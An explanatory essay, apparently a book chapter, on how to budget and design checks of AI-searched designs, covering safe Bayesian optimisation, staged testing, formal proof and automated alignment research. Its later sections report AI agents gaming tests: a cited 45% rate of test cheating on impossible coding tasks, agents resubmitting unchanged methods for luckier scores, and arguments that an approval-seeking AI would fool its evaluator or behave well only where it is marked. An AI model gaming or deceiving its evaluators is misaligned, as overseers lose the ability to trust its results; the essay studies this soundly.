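Wu studied a related problem, in which a team chooses among ways of setting up an AI system, such as different prompts. In each round, the team uses one set-up on a new request, sees an easily obtained signal about the request, and can then ask for a trusted assessment, within a fixed budget. These assessments help the team find the better set-up on some kinds of request, but are wasted on others, where all the set-ups do equally well. The team doesn't know which kinds are which, but Wu's method assumes that it has a list of possibilities that includes the right one.

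In simulations where this was true, a version of the method lost 44% to 66% less quality over the whole run than a similar method that ignored the kind of request. The advantage disappeared when the assumed model of the feedback was wrong enough, and small errors about the quality of the set-ups reversed it. Wu then fitted the model to real data from JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, using 144 trusted labels. In that test, the method lost 12 to 16 times as much quality as one that spread its trusted assessments evenly. A team that doesn't already know where its checks will be informative may do better to spread them evenly.

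### WingBench

Yang and colleagues directly compared ways to use a small budget of checks on the wing-design benchmark introduced at the start, which allows 4,096 quick scores and 32 slow flow simulations per run. They ran each method ten times at each of three loads. The table shows how many runs ended with a wing that had a valid simulated score, followed by the average lift-to-drag ratio of those wings.

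| Method | Low load | Medium load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, fixed shortlist | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10, 33.2 | 5 of 10, 32.1 |
| Same search, guided by checks | 6 of 10, 16.8 | 10 of 10, 33.0 | 10 of 10, 31.6 |
| Differential evolution, guided by checks | 10 of 10, 17.5 | 10 of 10, 31.1 | 10 of 10, 27.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation, no cheap scores | 9 of 10, 10.6 | 7 of 10, 17.0 | 6 of 10, 12.8 |
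| AI agent | 10 of 10, 18.2 | 10 of 10, 33.0 | 10 of 10, 30.2 |

The first row covers two methods with nearly identical results. Both first used all their scores from the imperfect evaluator to shortlist 64 wings. One then checked the wings in order of score, while the other used each result to decide which to check next. Reordering the list didn't help, because the shortlisted wings shared the same faults. The method in the second row used its simulation results to change which wings it proposed. At medium load, 77% of its simulations returned a score, compared with 26% or 27% for the shortlist methods.

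Bayesian optimisation did badly on quality. Yang and colleagues suggest that 32 checks, many of which failed, were too few for a problem with 38 variables. It was also the only method in the table without access to the imperfect evaluator's scores, and it started with no earlier results, while the other optimisers started with 62 earlier simulations. The AI agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had different background data and could write its own analysis code. The table therefore doesn't compare the methods on equal terms. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of the evolutionary search, although even they spread their use of the evaluator differently over the run.

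Yang and colleagues also tested whether agents did better if they had to write reflections on their results or plan several steps ahead. After four checks, neither requirement consistently worked better than letting the agent work freely.

### How the cost of an error sets the amount of checking

Suppose a team is about to use a design that has a probability *q* of being bad, and using a bad design would cost as much as C checks. One more check that reliably detects the fault saves *q*C on average and costs 1, so it is worth running when *q*C is greater than 1. If the team estimates from an audit that *q* is 5%, it should check the design whenever a failure would cost more than 20 checks. A failure in a medicine or an aircraft part could cost thousands of times more than that, so a good audit result does not justify skipping the final check.

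The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses similar reasoning in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. A company first defines the question that an AI model will help answer and the model's exact role. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model's output compared with other evidence and on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The greater the risk, the stronger the evidence the company needs that the model is reliable for that role.

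In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which people in a drug trial have a low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go without inpatient monitoring. Relying on the model is high-risk because its prediction alone determines who goes unmonitored, and a mistake could be fatal. In another example, a model checks how full the vials are on a production line, and the company also measures a sample of vials before it releases a batch. An error could still harm patients, but the separate measurement reduces the model's influence.

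The draft is nonbinding advice and excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't cover the search for a new molecule. Its two factors still apply to a design campaign. An evaluator that only decides which enzymes go to the laboratory has little influence on whether a bad one reaches customers. If the team starts skipping laboratory tests, the same evaluator has a great deal of influence and needs a much stricter audit, even though the evaluator itself hasn't changed.

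### When to stop

Most good reasons for stopping a campaign are easier to apply if the team writes them down before the first check.

- *A design has cleared the bar.* If the team needs only one design that is good enough, it can stop once a candidate passes and fresh measurements confirm the result.
- *Another check would gain too little.* With Bayesian optimisation, the team can stop when the largest expected improvement is worth less than a check. In the earlier example, that means deciding whether 1.7 degrees is worth one more experiment. An overconfident model will make the team stop too soon, so recent results are a useful second guide. At medium load, the WingBench agent's best wing averaged 31.1 after four checks, 32.7 after 16 and 33.0 after 32, so the second half of the budget improved it by about 1%.
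- *The evaluator is doing worse than expected.* If 14% of the enzyme variants that pass the screen are really good, 20 checks in a row will all fail only about 5% of the time. A team that sees this should stop checking and examine the screen, because the remaining 80 checks may go the same way.
- *Only the reserved checks are left.* The team should set aside its confirmation checks at the start, and more of them if a failure would be costly. When the rest have gone, the search ends, even if the evaluator has just found a design with a higher score than any before it.

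## Checks that are dangerous or cannot reveal the flaw

So far, the only loss from a failed check has been the check itself. But a drone with bad control settings can crash on its test flight, and a bad dose can injure the patient who takes it. When testing can do harm, the team has to judge whether a design is safe before trying it. Other checks are harmless but can't reveal the flaw, however often the team repeats them.

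### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation favours uncertain designs because the worst outcome is a wasted check, which makes it reckless when a bad design can do damage. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced a safer version called SafeOpt. It starts from at least one design that the team already knows is safe and works outwards. The team sets a limit *h* that the measured value must never fall below, and supplies a number L, the fastest that the true value can change between similar designs. SafeOpt then certifies a new design *x*′ if some design *x* that it has already certified satisfies

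ℓ(*x*) − L × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*,

where ℓ(*x*) is the lower end of the model's confidence interval for *x*. In a variant, a design also qualifies if its own lower bound is at least *h*. Among the certified designs that might be the best or might help to certify others, SafeOpt tests the one it is least sure about.

Suppose a drone's controller has one setting, which ranges from 0 to 12, and the drone crashes if its stability score falls below 50 (the figures are invented). The score changes by at most 10 points per unit of the setting, and the model's lower bound is 2 points below each measurement. The team knows that a setting of 2 is safe.

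| Setting tested | Measured score | Lower bound | Highest setting certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 70 | 68 | 3.8 |
| 3.8 | 77 | 75 | 6.3 |
| 6.3 | 60 | 58 | 7.1 |
| 7.1 | 53 | 51 | 7.2 |

The first lower bound is 18 points above the limit, so the score can't fall to 50 within 1.8 units of the tested setting. The steps shrink as the score approaches the limit, and the search stops expanding before it reaches a crash. But if the score dips below 50 between 7.5 and 8 and then climbs to 85 at a setting of 12, SafeOpt never gets there. Sui and colleagues therefore prove only that, with a probability the team chooses, SafeOpt finds a design close to the best one it can reach safely and never tests an unsafe one.

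The proof assumes that the team has the right constants. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that in practice nobody does. The confidence interval is the model's prediction plus or minus β standard deviations. The formula for β needs an upper limit on the unknown function's "norm", which roughly measures how large and wiggly the function is. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to get that limit from realistic knowledge of a drone or a patient. As far as they could find, every implementation had simply picked a β, such as 2, 3 or 4.

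They tested the consequences by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function. With β fixed at 2, 2,862 runs tested at least one unsafe design. When they calculated β with a proper formula and the true norm, none did. When they put a quarter of the true norm into the same formula, 1,338 runs failed, although the formula was supposed to allow about 100. Choosing a very large norm to be careful can make the intervals so wide that SafeOpt certifies nothing new.

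Their first repair is the version with the proper formula, which still needs the norm. The second, called LoSBO, drops the norm from the safety rule. If a test at *x* gives a measurement *y*, and the measurement noise never exceeds E, then LoSBO certifies *x*′ when

*y* − E − L × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

The true value at *x* is at least *y* − E, and it can't fall by more than L times the distance from *x* to *x*′, so *x*′ must be safe. The statistical model now only chooses which certified design to test next, so a bad model can slow the search without making it dangerous.

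LoSBO still needs a value for L, which *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests taking from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. The team can't estimate L by experiment, because those experiments would already have to be safe. If the drone's score can really change by 20 points per unit, the second test in the table could have scored as low as 32. An engineer may be able to defend a value of L for a motor, but it is hard to see what value the enzyme team could use, because a single mutation can abolish an enzyme's activity.

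Values above a limit can also be dangerous. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) studies such cases, including drug doses, where a search for the highest value naturally moves towards the danger. Other methods, such as the one in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), measure safety separately from performance. All of these methods protect only against dangers that the team has thought of and can measure.

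### From simulation to wider use

Staged testing doesn't require a formula for how values change. The team first simulates a design, then tries it where a failure can't spread, such as in a sealed laboratory or on a tethered drone. Next, a few people use it, and later many do. Each stage should expose only as many people as the evidence from the previous stage justifies.

Testing in stages protects people mainly against harms that show up quickly. Suppose 300 people try an enzyme cleaner and nobody reacts badly. By the 3/*n* rule, the team can be 95% confident that the cleaner harms fewer than about 1% of users. If the next stage has 3,000 users, a rate of 1% would still mean 30 people harmed. If reactions appear at once, the team can stop after the first one, which would come after about 100 users on average. If reactions take a year to appear and the stage lasts a month, all 30 people will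 have used the cleaner before anyone knows it is harmful.

Testing in stages also requires each stage to resemble the next. In a sealed laboratory, trained adults wearing gloves handle the cleaner, so the test doesn't show what happens when children are around it or when people mix it with bleach.

### Harm too rare to observe

Ruling out a harm rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean checks, far more than most design campaigns can run. If the enzyme cleaner harms one user in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that no one in a 100-person trial will be harmed, but about 100 of a million customers would be. A single successful check can show that the enzyme digests its target, so a few checks can support a claim that a design is useful but not that it is safe.

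Evidence about what causes a harm can support broader conclusions than counting cases. If a type of allergic reaction depends on a stretch of protein that resembles a known allergen, the team can search the enzyme's sequence for such stretches. Finding none is evidence that the enzyme won't cause that reaction in any user, but it isn't evidence about harms with other causes.

Safety margins help when the team can measure how close a design comes to failing. Suppose an aircraft bracket breaks at an average load of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, about one bracket in 10,000 breaks at a load of 63. The team could get a fair estimate of the average and the spread by breaking 30 brackets. Checking the failure rate directly, with pass-or-fail tests at a load of 63, would take 30,000. But the failure rate calculated from 30 brackets is reliable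 only if the normal distribution also describes the weakest brackets. If one bracket in 1,000 has a hidden crack and breaks at a load of 63, the true failure rate is more than ten times higher, and a sample of 30 has a 97% chance of including no cracked brackets.

Using a design only where its effects can be reversed reduces the damage a flaw can do, but not the probability of a flaw. A company can restore the previous version of a scheduling program within minutes or drain an enzyme from a closed tank, but it can't recall an organism that reproduces in the wild. Capping how strongly the search selects for high scores also limits harm, but only to a multiple of the rate at which the proposer's designs usually cause harm, and someone still has to show that this rate is low.

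### When nobody sees the problem

Engineers usually get designs right by trying them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In the essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the dangerous cases are those where this process fails because nobody sees the problem.

One of his examples is leaded petrol. A laboratory test would have confirmed that it made engines run more smoothly. The harm to people's minds emerged over decades of large-scale use, so a test would have had to be just as long and as large to reveal it. But lead was known to be poisonous long before it was added to fuel, so people also ignored a warning.

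In another example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and the builder shares the plans. The design could easily be turned into a bomb, but the builder never thought to ask about that. The AI would have answered truthfully if asked. More checks of the generator's output would all pass, because they measure power and don't test whether the design can be turned into a bomb.

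Asking the AI which questions to ask doesn't fully solve this. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder from manure, charcoal and sulphur. One AI warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right. His only check is to test the powder, which is dangerous because he would be making explosives at home from a recipe he doesn't understand, given by an AI he has no reason to trust.

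Patching can make things worse. If a software company pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages, they can do so by making the program fail silently. Wentworth thinks training AI systems on human approval has the same effect, because it removes the faults people notice and leaves those they overlook. The examples show that checks can miss serious flaws but not how often they do, and only the leaded petrol case is real.

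### Whether careful evaluation favours good work

A related argument is that a sufficiently capable AI whose goal is the evaluator's approval would search for whatever fools the evaluator, even if the task were as simple as making diamonds. Compare a child who wants to work hard with one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second child grows cleverer, he finds ways to raise the rating without working, and his goal gives him every reason to look for them. Improving the evaluator as the AI improves might not help, because the AI knows how the evaluation works and aims at its weak points. The argument doesn't apply to every system that contains an evaluator. For example, a person who picks the most promising of three plans only mildly favors plans she has overrated.

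Other alignment researchers reply that whether fooling an evaluator is easier than doing good work depends on the evaluation. It is easier when the reader has only ten minutes. But these researchers expect good work to soon become the easier way to pass if the evaluation is long and well-informed critics look for flaws.

The counter-argument is that, among all possible ten-page proposals, those that only look good vastly outnumber those that also are good, because being good is an extra, complicated condition. Defenders of careful evaluation answer that the same argument would apply to proposals by human authors, and that it would make the evaluator's skill almost irrelevant, which they find implausible. The other side replies that human authors can inspect their own reasoning, so they don't have to rely on the finished text.

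We can't settle this from the count alone, because no proposer draws evenly from all possible documents. As with the pass-or-fail checkers described earlier, the answer depends on whether the share of bad proposals that pass stays well below the share of all proposals that are good. Longer evaluation should catch more careless mistakes and so lower the first share, but training the proposer against the evaluation can raise it again.

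The reply also assumes that the proposer can do good work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. If a proposer can't solve the problem, deception may be its only way to pass, so careful evaluation has to withstand the most deception on the hardest problems.

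### Formal proof

A formal proof is the strongest kind of check for some designs. The team writes a specification, an exact statement of what the design must do, and a computer verifies each step of an argument that the design meets it. The proof covers every input, including conditions nobody would have thought to test, so it can rule out even a one-in-a-trillion failure without running the design. Current models produce convincing but false proofs, as Bowkis and colleagues note, but a correct proof checker rejects them, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof.

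The proof does not show whether the specification captures what people wanted. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to contain exactly the original items rules out that program, but one that meets the new specification could still take a century to finish or send a copy of the data to a stranger. An intensive search will tend to find programs that exploit such omissions.

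A proof about a physical design applies to a mathematical model of it. LoSBO's safety proof is correct, but the drone can crash if the true value changes faster than the assumed bound L. Some goals are also hard to specify. Proving an enzyme harmless, for example, would require a formal definition of harm and an accurate model of everyone who might touch it.

Proof is still useful because a specification is often much shorter than the design, so people can study it closely. Once they correct an omission in the specification, the correction applies to every later design. But they have to notice the omission themselves, because a proof covers only the requirements in the specification.

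### AI-proposed alignment methods

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, faces both problems. If an AI proposes a new training method, the design is the method, and the real check is to see how the trained system behaves when people rely on it. That check could be dangerous if the system is powerful, and it might miss the flaw if the system behaves badly only in rare situations.

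Some of this research is easier to evaluate than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. In "number go up" work, people can see whether a clear score has improved. In "normal science", they rely on experiments, predictions and mathematics, which have a good track record. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to evaluate an argument just by thinking about it, which has a much weaker track record.

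Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, and proposes using them to improve the evaluation of the third. For example, researchers could train an AI on the easiest physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still mark, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't mark. This tests the process that produces the answers instead of each answer. It fails if the AI is deliberately misleading its testers, because the AI could behave well on the problems they can mark and badly on the rest.

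Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the first kind of work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. They chose ten faults in language models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes and submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents could see one another's results.

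The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that fixed two benchmarks and left a third unchanged scored zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues kept several tests out of the search:

| Test | How they used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out benchmark | Hidden from the agents | The top-scoring method beat the untreated model on all ten faults |
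| Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns | Played no part in choosing methods | Better for almost every fault and length of conversation |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | Not used in the search | The gains carried over |

The held-out benchmark was used to choose which leading method to take forward to the last two tests, so Petri gives the cleaner evidence. When agents raised the score on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, which is good evidence for scoring a design in several ways, at least for faults like these.

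The best automated method also beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven faults where the two competed, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The automated score was the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it is partly due to luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

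Some agents tried to exploit that luck. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods for cheating, and 26 of those were attempts to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor may have missed other cheating, and these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

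In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model's Petri score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is weaker evidence than the main study because the search directly optimized that score.

All of this research tries to improve scores for faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues describe the benchmarks as stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and they didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They list unknown and rare faults as an unsolved problem because agents have no score to improve for them. One of their suggestions is to train a model to predict the faults of each new AI generation from those of earlier ones, but such a model could learn only from faults that somebody eventually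 found.

Someone must also decide whether the results as a whole show that a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this judgement could be badly wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Ten papers may all suggest that a system is safe and all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Training on human approval also leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here that experiment may be the release of a dangerous system.

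Under one plan, each generation of AI helps to establish that the next is safe before people put it to work. This is staged testing with a different tester at each stage. If each hand-over had an independent 5% chance (an invented figure) of a serious, unnoticed error, the chance of at least one such error in ten hand-overs would be about 40%. The risks may not be independent, because a system that people wrongly approved would help to assess its successor.
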